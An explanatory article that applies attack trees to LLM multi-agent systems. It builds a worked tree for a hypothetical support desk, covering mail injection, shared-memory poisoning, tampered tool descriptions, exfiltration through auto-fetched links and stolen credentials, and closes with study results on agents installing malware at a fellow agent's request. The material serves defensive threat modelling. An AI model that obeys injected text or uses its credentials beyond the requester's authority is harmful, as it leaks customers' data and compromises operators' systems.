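# Attack trees for LLM agent systems: alternative routes to unauthorised access and the choice of defences

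## Agent systems, trust boundaries and attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, and the levels below split it into alternative routes and the steps each route needs. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s for targets such as safes, encrypted email and elections, and they now also draw them for software built around large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots. A company that lets an LLM search its customer records and send its email gives attackers a new route to both, and an attacker may only need to place some text where the model will read it.

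### What an agent system contains

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is any function that the surrounding software will run when the model calls it, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. The model only produces text. The software extracts the tool call from that text, runs it and adds the result to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes again.

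Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write this loop as a function:

(T, r) = agent(c, E)

Here c is the agent's context and E is the latest input: a user's request, a tool's result, or a relevant passage the system found in a document store. The agent returns a set of calls T and a reply r, and both join the context for the next turn. The round ends when the agent makes no more calls. T depends on all of E, including any part that a stranger may have written.

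Each agent in this model has an LLM, a set of tools and a memory. The memory holds text from earlier steps or conversations, so a sentence the agent reads on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. If several agents share one memory, one agent may read the sentence on Monday and another may act on it on Friday.

In a multi-agent system, several LLM agents with different roles and permissions pass work to one another. Often one of them is a coordinator, which receives the request, makes a plan and assigns the parts. IsolateGPT, a research design that Ji and colleagues tested, has a central "hub" model that plans and a separate "spoke" model for each tool. In other systems, the agents message one another directly or broadcast to the whole group.

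Credentials and outbound channels also matter a great deal to an attacker. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a tool uses to prove it is allowed to access a database or an account. They often belong to the company that runs the agent, so they carry far more rights than the person talking to the agent has. Outbound channels are the paths by which data can leave the system, such as an email, a request to a website or the agent's reply.

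### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements and pastes in each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model complies. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate had no access to the system and only wrote text that the system later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text in.

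Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that programmers solved. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. An LLM does not allow this separation. It takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which contains both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to give the instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. David C thinks that all of these try to impose a distinction that the technology does not make, and that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

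Ji and colleagues tested an attack on SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, in a smart-home setting. The owner asked the agent to read out guests' messages, and the researchers appended a guest's instruction to open the front door. They found the attack still highly feasible. In *MATRA*, a risk assessment method for agent systems, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that present defences make injection less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. They compare an injected prompt to injected program code and focus on what happens after the injection has worked.

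### Trust boundaries and escalation

The consequences depend on what the fooled model can reach. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that have different privileges or trustworthiness. Engineers usually look for these boundaries on a data flow diagram, which shows where a system's data comes from, what handles it and where it is stored. In Microsoft's guide *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues draw processes as circles, data stores as pairs of parallel lines, and outside people or systems as rectangles. Arrows show data flows, and dotted lines mark trust boundaries.

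Their worked example is a company whose sales staff send accounting files from laptops to a central server. The first draft of the diagram shows the software on both sides of the dotted line. The improved draft replaces everything on the laptop side with an empty rectangle that sends data, because an attacker who controls a laptop does not have to use the company's program or follow its protocol.

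Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries, the dotted lines, perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram, and point out that people who trust a dentist with their teeth would not let the dentist change their spark plugs. A designer can draw a boundary between a customer's email and the model that reads it, but once the model reads the email, it sits in the same context as the operator's instructions, and designers cannot rely on the model to keep the two apart. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce the boundary, for instance when it decides whether to run a tool call. David C recommends safeguards of this kind and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

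Escalation means gaining the use of permissions that the attacker did not start with. On a shared computer, the attacker may gain access to another user's files (horizontal escalation) or control of the whole machine (vertical escalation). In an agent system, a customer who is allowed to see only their own orders has escalated if an agent fetches someone else's orders for them.

Ji and colleagues use "privilege escalation" more broadly, for any agent action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. Under this definition, even an injected instruction to look up tomorrow's weather counts. The broad definition covers many kinds of attack with one test, but they acknowledge that the minimal set is often unknown in advance. The narrower sense works better for an attack tree because it compares what the attacker can do before and after each step.

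### The confused deputy

The agent in that example used its credentials on the customer's behalf, without the customer ever obtaining them. A privileged program that misuses its authority at another's request is called a confused deputy. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the incident as "a nearly true story".

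Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the language features people used and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

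It is hard to say which part was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, which would keep the two authorities separate.

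An LLM agent is in much the same position as the compiler because it holds its operator's credentials and acts on text from customers, websites and other agents. Tymshare could in principle repair its compiler, but David C describes the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage. Ji and colleagues derive five ways into an agent system from their formal model: the user's own query, tool results, retrieved documents, messages between agents, and an untrusted third-party agent.

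### The attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) brought the method to a wide audience in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers. Schneier had already filed for a patent on it in December 1996. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) had set out a way to match a system's weaknesses against the resources, access and risk tolerance of its likely attackers. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, an account by the software vendor Amenaza, that paper came out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and Edward Amoroso had already described very similar "threat trees" in a book.

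Schneier's example is a safe. In outline form the tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
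  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later

The root is the attacker's goal. An OR node is a subgoal that the attacker reaches if any one of its children succeeds, while an AND node requires all of its children to succeed. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must be listening and the owner must say the combination aloud. A leaf is a single attack step that the analyst does not split further.

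A route is a set of leaves that together achieve the root goal, with all of them needed. This tree has nine leaves and eight routes. Seven routes have one leaf each, and the eavesdropping route has two, joined by an AND node. A cut set is a set of leaves whose prevention blocks every route, and it is minimal if the defender can leave none of them out. A goal with many alternative routes is hard to defend because the defender must block all of them. To protect the safe completely, the defender must prevent all seven single-leaf attacks but can choose which of the two eavesdropping steps to prevent, so there are two minimal cut sets of eight leaves each.

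Schneier then attaches invented values to the leaves. When each leaf is marked possible or impossible, only cutting the safe open and bribing the owner remain possible. When the leaves have prices, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node as much as all its children together. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. If a pay rise made the person who knows the combination harder to corrupt, and the bribe rose to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, presumably the price of having somebody make threats. The pay rise would add $60,000 to the price of the bribe but only $40,000 to the price of opening the safe without special equipment, because another branch would then be the cheapest.

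The nodes of an attack tree should show whether the attacker needs all the steps below them or just one. *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling (Shostack, 2014), includes an outline for an attack on voting equipment with the entries "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access". The attacker needs both, in that order, but the outline alone does not show this. A sequential AND node does, because it requires all its children and fixes their order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formalises this node. Adding a defence node, which attaches a countermeasure to the step it hinders, makes the diagram an attack-defence tree. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) surveys the large family of models that includes attack-defence trees and attack graphs.

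### Threat lists and what they leave out

Many security reviews start from a list of threats instead of a goal. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) proposed the best-known list, STRIDE, for use across Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues apply the list to each element of a data flow diagram. A process is open to all six threats. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an outside party is open to spoofing and repudiation.

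STRIDE helps analysts avoid overlooking threats, but the table of elements and threats it produces doesn't show which threats lead to others. Its inventors, Kohnfelder and Garg, knew that attacks have several steps, and wrote that one minor break-in can lead to another until the damage is substantial. Hernan and colleagues concede they cannot show that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined into a system, and they observe that threats often appear only then. Even so, they advise analysts not to spend too much effort tracking follow-up consequences. That may be sensible for a sales database, but follow-up consequences make up most of an attack on a system of LLM agents, where injected text does its harm through someone else's tools.

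The lists for AI systems take the same form. OWASP (2026), a community project on software security, published its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 and keeps a separate list for agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first on the LLM list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven risks are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. The ranking is better supported than those in earlier editions because, according to OWASP's announcement, the project tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents.

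For an attacker who wants another customer's records, prompt injection is a step towards that goal and sensitive information disclosure is the result. Excessive agency, which means that an agent has more tools or permissions than its job requires, is the condition that makes the injection useful. The list ranks these three risks first, second and third, but it doesn't show that in a particular system the leak may require both injection and excessive agency. In that case, removing the excess permission would stop the leak even when injection succeeds.

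Van hamme and colleagues object that such catalogues mainly describe classes of issue and give a company no way to trace a path from a harm it fears to the specific weak points in its own system. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that existing taxonomies sort threats by type of attack without identifying which component is vulnerable, and proposes seven layers to correct this. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, notes that STRIDE does not explicitly consider interactions between agents, and also uses seven layers, with a long list of threats for each. Layers help an analyst locate a threat, but someone still has to work out which threat on which layer makes the next one possible. Van hamme and colleagues use the catalogues in that work, alongside the data flow diagram, as a source of techniques for filling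 in the lower parts of a tree.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) gives a small example of an attack that a list cannot represent. A research agent searches the web and writes reports, and a more privileged trading agent reads the reports and can place orders. An attacker wants the trading agent to buy something. First, text on a web page has to make the research agent copy a string into its report. Then that string has to make the trading agent place the order. The attacker needs both steps, in that order, so they belong under a sequential AND node. The example assumes that an attacker who can get one string into the report can get any string in. If the research agent paraphrases what it finds, the first step could succeed without delivering the text that the second one needs.

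If the trading agent also reads a shared memory or receives market news through its own tool, the attacker has other routes to the same order, and a filter on the research agent's web search does not block them. In an attack tree, the unauthorised order is the root, each route is a branch below an OR node, and the filter covers only one branch.

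## Building the tree from goal to steps

An analyst draws an attack tree from the top down, but much of the work is finding out beforehand what the system holds, which agents can reach it and where text from strangers gets in. Van hamme and colleagues, who assessed a personal assistant, and Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), who assessed a hospital assistant in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, both model the system and its trust boundaries before they draw any tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi then collect threats for each component and arrange them under three attacker goals, while Van hamme and colleagues ask which harms the business fears and then look for threats that could cause them. Starting from harms reduces the effort put into threats that lead to no serious harm, and it works well for a small system such as a support desk.

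### A support desk and its permissions

A hypothetical company answers its customers' mail with four LLM agents. The mail agent reads each message and works out what the customer wants. The coordinator decides which agent does what. The records agent queries the customer database, and the reply agent writes and sends the answer, with a copy to the support staff. The mail agent also leaves notes about open cases in a shared memory, which the records agent reads when it returns to a case. An outside supplier provides the records agent's database tool and the description that the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it.

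The first step is to list the assets and who can access them. The desk's assets are the customer database, the credential that opens it, the shared memory and the company's mail account. For each asset, Van hamme and colleagues ask the owner how badly the business would suffer if the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and grade the answer low, moderate or high. A leak of the customer database would be graded high. The shared memory contains only case notes, so a leak from it would probably be graded low.

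| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Incoming mail | Write to shared memory; send requests to the coordinator |
| Coordinator | Requests from the mail agent | Give tasks to the records agent and the reply agent |
| Records agent | Tasks, shared memory, the tool description, query results | Read any customer's record |
| Reply agent | Tasks and the records agent's results | Send mail to any address |

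The records agent needs only the record of the customer whose case is open, but its credential covers every customer. The mail agent reads text from anyone and has no access to the database. An attacker who writes to the desk therefore has to get from the first row of the table to the third, and then get the data out through the fourth.

### Data flows and boundaries

The data flow diagram comes next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agent systems, lists the boundary crossings that most often matter: from outside content into a model's context, from a document store to an agent, from memory into a later session, from an agent to its tools or the machine it runs on, from one agent to another, and from a tool registry to the developer who installs the tools. The desk has most of these. It also needs a boundary where mail leaves the company, which the survey does not list separately.

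Ordinary data flow diagrams do not show which arrows carry only data and which can carry instructions. In 2025 Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, proposed that diagrams of agent systems should show this. Beck separates "parameter-only" tools, which a model can call with just a name and a few values, from "instruction-enabled" tools, which come with text explaining how to use them. A tool that lists emails can be parameter-only, but one that schedules recurring meetings takes many inputs and probably needs instructions. Whoever writes those instructions can steer the model. On the desk's diagram, the arrow from the tool supplier to the records agent can carry instructions, although its content looks like documentation.

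Beck also wants the diagram to show where agents exchange goals. The coordinator sends tasks to the records agent as free text, which can contain a stranger's goal as easily as the company's. If the coordinator could send only a customer number and the name of a fixed query, a stranger could convey much less to the records agent.

Each of the desk's four agents gets its own boundary, and so does the shared memory, even though one company runs all the agents. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide their hospital system into eight zones, treat every flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assume that flows inside a zone are secure because its parts trust each other. If all four agents shared a zone, that assumption would hide everything that happens between the arrival of an email and the database query. The agents also differ in privilege, and *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that models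 refused malicious commands from a user but ran them when a fellow agent sent them.

### The attacker and the root goal

The tree also depends on who is attacking and where they start. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards institute, counts hostile attackers, human error, failures of equipment or software, and outside disasters as sources of threats. Van hamme and colleagues keep only the hostile sources that have a believable motive and some way to reach the system. For the desk, the candidates are:

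- an outsider with no account, who can send mail;
- a customer, who can send mail and has a record of their own in the database;
- a compromised supplier, who can change the database tool or its description;
- the model's own error, which needs no attacker.

In an accident, for example, a records agent might confuse two customers with the same name, causing the reply agent to mail one of them details of the other's orders. Van hamme and colleagues hold that an assessment should always include accidents when agents run tools on their own. Accidents need a separate tree, though, because nobody plans them and no filter for hidden instructions would prevent them.

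The attacker in this example is a dishonest customer who can pay for help, for instance by buying a stolen database credential or bribing someone at the supplier. A customer without money or contacts would have fewer routes.

The root goal should name the asset, the harm and the attacker. In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), the security consultant Christian Schneider (not Bruce Schneier, of the safe example) considers the root the hard part of the tree and warns that a root such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a tree that is just as vague three levels down. Schneider recommends writing the goal the way product teams describe features, with a persona, a wish and a reason. For the desk, the goal could be "As a customer, I want to obtain another customer's records so that I can impersonate them to their bank." The reason helps later in judging how serious the harm is. If nobody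 can think of a persona for the goal, it is usually not a threat.

Even a well-worded goal can leave out the attacker's starting position. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) solves this by writing each node as a pair, ⟨ι, γ⟩, where ι describes the system before the attack and γ describes it afterwards. Its example is a building with a safe in the inner room. At the start, the attacker is outside without keys, both doors are locked and a camera is on. At the end, the attacker is in the inner room and the camera has not detected them. The example doesn't specify whether a window is open, because the analyst cannot know.

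The desk's root in this form is:

- **Before:** the attacker has a customer account, can send mail and holds no database credential.
- **After:** the attacker holds another customer's record.

The difference between the two is the escalation.

### Objectives, techniques and entry points

Van hamme and colleagues build the tree below the root in three passes. They split the root into objectives that must all succeed, list alternative techniques for each objective, and then tie each technique to a concrete entry point in the system. For data theft, the two objectives are to manipulate the model's behaviour and to get the data out of the system. For the theft to succeed on the desk, the records agent has to fetch another customer's records, and those records have to reach the attacker.

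Shostack advises beginners to build trees with OR nodes only. This keeps the drawing simple, and it works for a tree about getting into a building, where any door or window will do. It would misrepresent the desk, because obeying hidden text would count as a complete theft on its own, and so would sending mail.

The next pass adds techniques. For example, an attacker might use indirect prompt injection to make the records agent fetch the wrong records. This doesn't specify where the injected text arrives. It could be in a mail or in a tool description, and different people control those two channels. The third pass therefore replaces the general technique with specific steps such as "the mail agent obeys text hidden in a mail". The list should include alternatives that look unattractive today, because one of them may become the easiest once the company has blocked the others. NIST describes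 how attackers respond to a new safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method.

The result is this tree, in which "in order" marks a sequential AND node:

- One customer obtains another's records (OR)
  - Through the agents (AND, in order)
    - The records agent fetches the records (OR)
      - By a direct request (AND, in order): **m**, then **d**
      - Through shared memory (AND, in order): **m**, then **w**, then **r**
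      - Through the tool description: **t**
    - The records reach the attacker (OR)
      - By mail: **e**
      - In a link: **f**
  - With a stolen database credential: **c**

Each letter is a leaf, and each leaf crosses a boundary on the data flow diagram.

| Leaf | Step | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| m | The mail agent obeys text hidden in a mail | Outside mail to the mail agent |
| d | The coordinator passes the request on and the records agent runs it | Coordinator to records agent |
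| w | The mail agent writes the text to shared memory | Mail agent to shared memory |
| r | The records agent later obeys that text | Shared memory to records agent |
| t | The records agent obeys a tampered tool description | Tool supplier to records agent |
| e | The data leaves by mail | Reply agent to outside mail |
| f | The data leaves in a link that a client fetches | Staff's mail client to an outside web server |
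| c | The attacker uses a stolen credential directly | Outside network to database |

In leaf f, the reply contains a link whose address includes the stolen data. A copy of the reply goes to the support staff. Their mail client fetches the link without anyone clicking on it, as some clients do with pictures, and that request sends the data to a web server the attacker controls.

Leaf c sits outside the large AND node because an attacker who logs in to the database directly needs neither a fooled agent nor an outgoing mail. As a formula, the whole tree is:

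Root = (((m AND d) OR (m AND w AND r) OR t) AND (e OR f)) OR c

The formula leaves out the order of the steps, which does not affect which sets of leaves are enough to reach the goal. There are seven such routes: {m, d, e}, {m, d, f}, {m, w, r, e}, {m, w, r, f}, {t, e}, {t, f} and {c}. Leaf m appears twice in the tree but is the same step in both places, so blocking it closes both branches, and a probability calculation must not treat the two copies as independent events.

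### Preconditions, execution and impact

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each attack into three phases. Preconditions are what must already be true for the attack to be possible. Execution is what the attacker does and how the system responds. The final impact is the resulting harm. For indirect prompt injection in their hospital system, the precondition is that the assistant uses outside resources, such as a translator or a knowledge base, without cleaning what they return. In the execution phase, the attacker hides a malicious instruction in one of those resources. The impact is that the assistant recommends a drug the patient should not have.

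For the desk's route through shared memory, the phases look like this:

- **Preconditions:** the mail agent can write to a memory that the records agent reads; the database credential covers every customer; the reply agent can mail any address.
- **Execution:** the attacker sends a mail with hidden text, the mail agent copies the text into memory, the records agent later follows it and fetches the records, and the reply agent mails them out.
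- **Impact:** the attacker holds another customer's records and can use them for fraud.

The preconditions all hold before the attacker writes anything, and the company can change any of them without knowing who the attacker is. The execution steps are uncertain because each depends on how a model responds to a piece of text.

The split also reveals weaknesses that several attacks share. Nagaraja and Bahsi notice that indirect prompt injection and knowledge base poisoning both depend on unsanitised third-party input. On the desk, all seven routes depend on a credential that can read every customer's record. This is a standing condition rather than a step, so it doesn't appear in any leaf of the tree, and an analyst who recorded only the leaves could overlook it.

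Published trees often mix conditions and steps. Schneider gives a tree for a developer's assistant that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The root, the theft of the developer's credentials, has four children under an AND node. Two are steps, in which the developer installs a malicious tool server and malicious instructions reach the agent. The other two are conditions, namely that the server has access to stored credentials and that the agent can make outbound network calls. Including the conditions is reasonable because removing either one stops the attack, but it would make little sense to ask how much it costs an attacker to perform them. The desk's tree records its conditions beside the leaves instead of including them as nodes.

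Preconditions also determine which AND nodes need an order. In Audinot and colleagues' building example, the attacker can unlock the second door only once the first is unlocked, so those steps form a sequence. The attacker can take the second key and switch off the camera in either order, because neither step depends on the other. On the desk, the records agent cannot obey text in shared memory until the mail agent has put it there, so w must come before r.

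### When to stop splitting

An analyst could go on splitting steps indefinitely. For example, "the mail agent obeys hidden text" could become "the mail passes the spam filter", "the mail agent reads the hidden part" and "the model gives it priority over its own instructions". A leaf is small enough when someone could test it or estimate its difficulty, and when every defence under consideration hinders either the whole leaf or none of it.

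Leaf d is a borderline case under this rule because it covers both the coordinator's decision to pass the request on and the records agent's decision to run it. The text also has to cross from the mail agent to the coordinator first. The table lists only the crossing into the records agent, where privilege increases, because the coordinator cannot read the database. One leaf is enough while the company tests the two agents together. The company would have to split d in two if it put a check inside the coordinator or wanted to know which agent was easier to fool.

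The tampered tool description, t, is similar. Schneider distinguishes a description that contains malicious instructions from the start from a "rug pull", in which the supplier's tool changes after the customer has approved it. A company can record a cryptographic hash of the description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) when it approves the tool, and compare it before each use. This check catches a description that changes later but not one that was already malicious at approval, so a company considering this defence should split t. Schneider adds that a supplier can change what the tool does without changing its description, which leaves the hash the same. That attack would be a different leaf, because it doesn't require the records agent to obey any text.

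Leaf e, "the data leaves by mail", covers two routes that differ more subtly. When the attacker's own mail triggers the theft directly, the case belongs to the attacker and the reply goes to them anyway. When the text waits in shared memory, the records agent may act on it during somebody else's case, and the attacker then also needs the reply agent to send the data to a different address. The second route is therefore probably harder. A single leaf is acceptable in a first draft, but an analyst who wanted to compare the two routes closely would give each its own leaf.

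Shostack recommends keeping each tree to one page and making any branch that grows too large the root of its own tree. The stolen-credential branch is a good candidate, since the ways to steal a password could fill many pages and have little to do with LLM agents.

### Checking for missing routes

A missing branch is more dangerous than an irrelevant one because, according to Audinot and colleagues, an incomplete tree can give wrong estimates of an attack's cost or probability, while irrelevant branches mainly slow the analysis. They define four degrees of fit between a parent node and its children. In a "meet", the weakest, at least one path through the system achieves both the parent's goal and the combination of its children. In an "under-match", every path the children describe achieves the parent's goal, but other paths may achieve it too. In an "over-match", the children cover every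 path that achieves the goal, but may also include paths that do not. In a "match", the children cover exactly the paths that achieve the goal.

These definitions need a model that lists the system's possible states and the moves between them. Building one for a desk of LLM agents would be very hard, since what an agent does next can depend on any sentence it has read. But an analyst can still ask of each node whether its children really achieve it and whether it could happen another way. The second question is Shostack's test for completeness. Three methods make the answer depend less on the analyst's imagination.

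The first method is to **walk every boundary crossing**. The analyst goes through the data flow diagram arrow by arrow, asks what an attacker could send along each one, and checks that a leaf covers it. In the desk's diagram, the arrow from the database to the records agent has no leaf. A customer's record may include text that the customer wrote, such as a note for the delivery driver, and the records agent reads it whenever it handles that customer's case. An attacker could put hidden instructions in their own delivery note and then send a harmless mail. This route needs neither m nor d, and a filter on incoming mail would not catch it.

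The second is to **work backward from every holder of the permission**. The analyst asks who or what can read another customer's record, and then who can get each of them to do it. The records agent, anyone with its credential, the database administrators, the support staff and the backup program can all read it. An attacker might telephone the staff, or write to the desk, claim to be the other customer and ask for "their" order history. An analyst preoccupied with prompt injection could easily miss the written request, because it contains no hidden instructions and every agent would be doing its job.

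The third is to **compare the tree with threat catalogues**. *Question 2*, a guide from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at the research organisation MITRE, does this with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. It starts with a brainstormed tree for the theft of location data from a medical device, compares each step with the techniques in the catalogue, and adds nodes for techniques the brainstorming missed. Steps with no match stay in the tree, because an attack can be possible before anyone has seen it. The guide also keeps techniques from incidents in which the attackers had a different goal, since intruders often go through one company to reach its customers or partners.

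For agent systems, OWASP's lists can serve the same purpose. They include supply chain risks, so an analyst who had thought only about incoming mail might discover the tampered tool description. But Audinot and colleagues caution that trees assembled from libraries of standard threats may not fit the system at hand, so each node borrowed from the lists needs a corresponding arrow on the diagram.

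To keep the example small, suppose that the database tool removes free text written by customers, the company checks the identity of anyone who asks for records, and it has secured the staff and the backups separately. These measures block the routes through delivery notes, impersonation, staff and backups, so the formula leaves them out. Shostack advises analysts to mark such nodes as blocked instead of deleting them, so that others can see that someone considered the attack, and to test the assumption if in doubt. If an update to the database tool began to return delivery notes, the company would know which branch to reopen.

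None of these checks proves that a tree is complete. Van hamme and colleagues concede that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues limit their trees, but say that the tree's structure makes gaps easier to find. When somebody publishes a new technique, the analyst can see which objective it serves and which harms it could lead to.

### Starting from the entry points instead

Schneider works in the opposite direction, from the places where malicious text can enter towards the harm it can do. The method divides an agent system into five zones:

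1. input surfaces, which include mail, retrieved documents and tool descriptions;
2. planning and reasoning, where the model interprets its goal and chooses tools;
3. tool execution;
4. memory and state;
5. communication between agents.

The analyst places each component in one of five zones and lists the entry points in every zone. For each entry point, the analyst makes up a concrete story and follows it through all five zones, asking at each one what could go wrong and what would happen if the controls failed. Only the stories with the highest risk become attack trees. The analyst tags the trees' nodes with risks from OWASP's list for agents and uses the tags to find suitable controls and the matching requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Finally, the analyst tries to defeat each control and checks the result against the seven layers of Huang's framework.

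One of Schneider's stories takes place in a customer service system much like the desk. A triage agent routes requests, a knowledge agent looks things up, a transaction agent changes accounts and a supervisor coordinates them. A customer hides instructions in a support request. The triage agent passes them to the knowledge agent along with the request, and the knowledge agent passes them on with its findings. The transaction agent then makes an unauthorised change to an account because the request came from agents it trusts. The supervisor logs a normal transaction. Each agent has worked as designed, so a monitor that checks the agents one at a time detects nothing wrong.

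This approach is good at finding routes like the one through the desk's shared memory. An analyst who follows hidden text forward from the mail agent has to ask what happens in the memory zone, and so finds w and r. An analyst who starts from the assets could overlook the memory because it contains nothing worth stealing. Van hamme and colleagues have so far demonstrated their asset-first method only on a single-agent system, and they say it may need extending to follow attacks from one agent to another.

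The zone method is weaker on attacks that do not involve the agents. A stolen database credential puts no malicious text in any zone, so a story that starts from malicious text never reaches c. The analyst might find c only in the final check, where one of the seven layers covers deployment and infrastructure. An analyst who starts from the database and asks who can read it finds c almost at once. The zone method also requires someone to decide which stories are risky before any tree exists, so an alternative that looked too unlikely for a tree will be missing from the analysis when the company blocks the likelier ones.

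Working from assets has a corresponding weakness at the top of the tree, since a harm that nobody listed gets no tree. Schneider tries to widen the list by treating every agent as a possible adversary, whether it has gone rogue or been hijacked. One resulting goal is for a compromised coordinating agent to reroute approvals so that fraudulent transactions look legitimate. A company that listed only its databases and credentials might miss this goal.

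In its guide, NIST allows an assessment to start from threats, from assets and their loss, or from weaknesses, but warns that the choice can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified. It advises adding a second starting point. For an agent system, that could mean taking the root and the objectives from the list of assets, then tracing an attack scenario forward from every entry point and checking whether it ends at a leaf already in the tree.

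Schneider's last phase includes a quick test that works with either method. Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Schneider checks every type of session for this combination and advises designers to remove one of the three wherever it occurs. On the desk, the mail agent reads untrusted content, the records agent has the private data and the reply agent can send messages outside. No agent has all three, so checking each agent separately would miss the combination. The test has to cover everything that happens between a customer's mail and the reply.

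## How an attacker gets from one agent to the next

On the support desk, an attacker who can only send mail needs to use the records agent's database access and the reply agent's ability to send mail. Most steps that let an attacker use another agent's permissions fall into five kinds.

| Step | What the attacker starts with | Boundary crossed | Permission gained | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
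| Delegated request | Text that a low-privilege agent will read | One agent to a more privileged one | Use of the second agent's tools | A check, outside the model, of whether the original requester may have the action |
| Stored instruction | Text that an agent will save | Shared memory or knowledge base to a later reader | Use of the later reader's tools | Keeping strangers' text out of memory that privileged agents read |
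| Tampered tool | Control of a tool or its description | Tool supplier to agent | Use of everything the agent can reach | Fixed, approved versions and few other tools beside them |
| Forged message | Access to the channel, or control of an agent's displayed name | One agent to another | Whatever the receiver allows the supposed sender | Signatures that the tool checks |
| Over-broad credential | Control of an agent, or a copy of its credential | Agent to database or other service | Everything the credential covers | Short-lived credentials limited to one task |

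*Conflux* (2026) defines an action as escalating privilege if anyone who influenced it is not authorised for it at the moment the software carries it out, regardless of how many agents handled the request. Legitimate delegation also lets someone do more than before, but *Conflux* treats it as secure when it is explicit, recorded and limited to authority the giver already has. The desk's coordinator meets none of these conditions because it passes on tasks as free text that doesn't record whom the records agent is acting for.

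### A request to a more privileged agent

In leaf d on the desk, the coordinator takes the role of user by passing a request to the records agent, which runs it. This works only if the records agent treats the request as approved. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are particularly prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question a user's authority.

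The best-known test of this step is *The Dark Side of LLMs*, from July 2025. It tested three ways of getting each of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to install malware on a test machine. In the first, a user typed the malicious prompt to an agent that could run terminal commands. In the second, the agent retrieved a document that contained the prompt in tiny white text. In the third, multi-agent test, the agent that read the document had no terminal, so it passed the command to a second agent that had one.

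Seventeen of the 18 models ran the malware when the user told them to, 15 ran it after reading the command in the document, and all 18 ran it when the other agent told them to. The three that refused the command in the document were Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. Five models ran the user's command even after identifying it as malicious.

The researchers tried six prompts, each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded, so "all 18" does not mean that the attack always worked. In the multi-agent setting, one prompt worked on every model and another on only nine. The difference between the settings was still large for some models. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware with one of the six prompts when it read them in a document, and with five when another agent sent the command.

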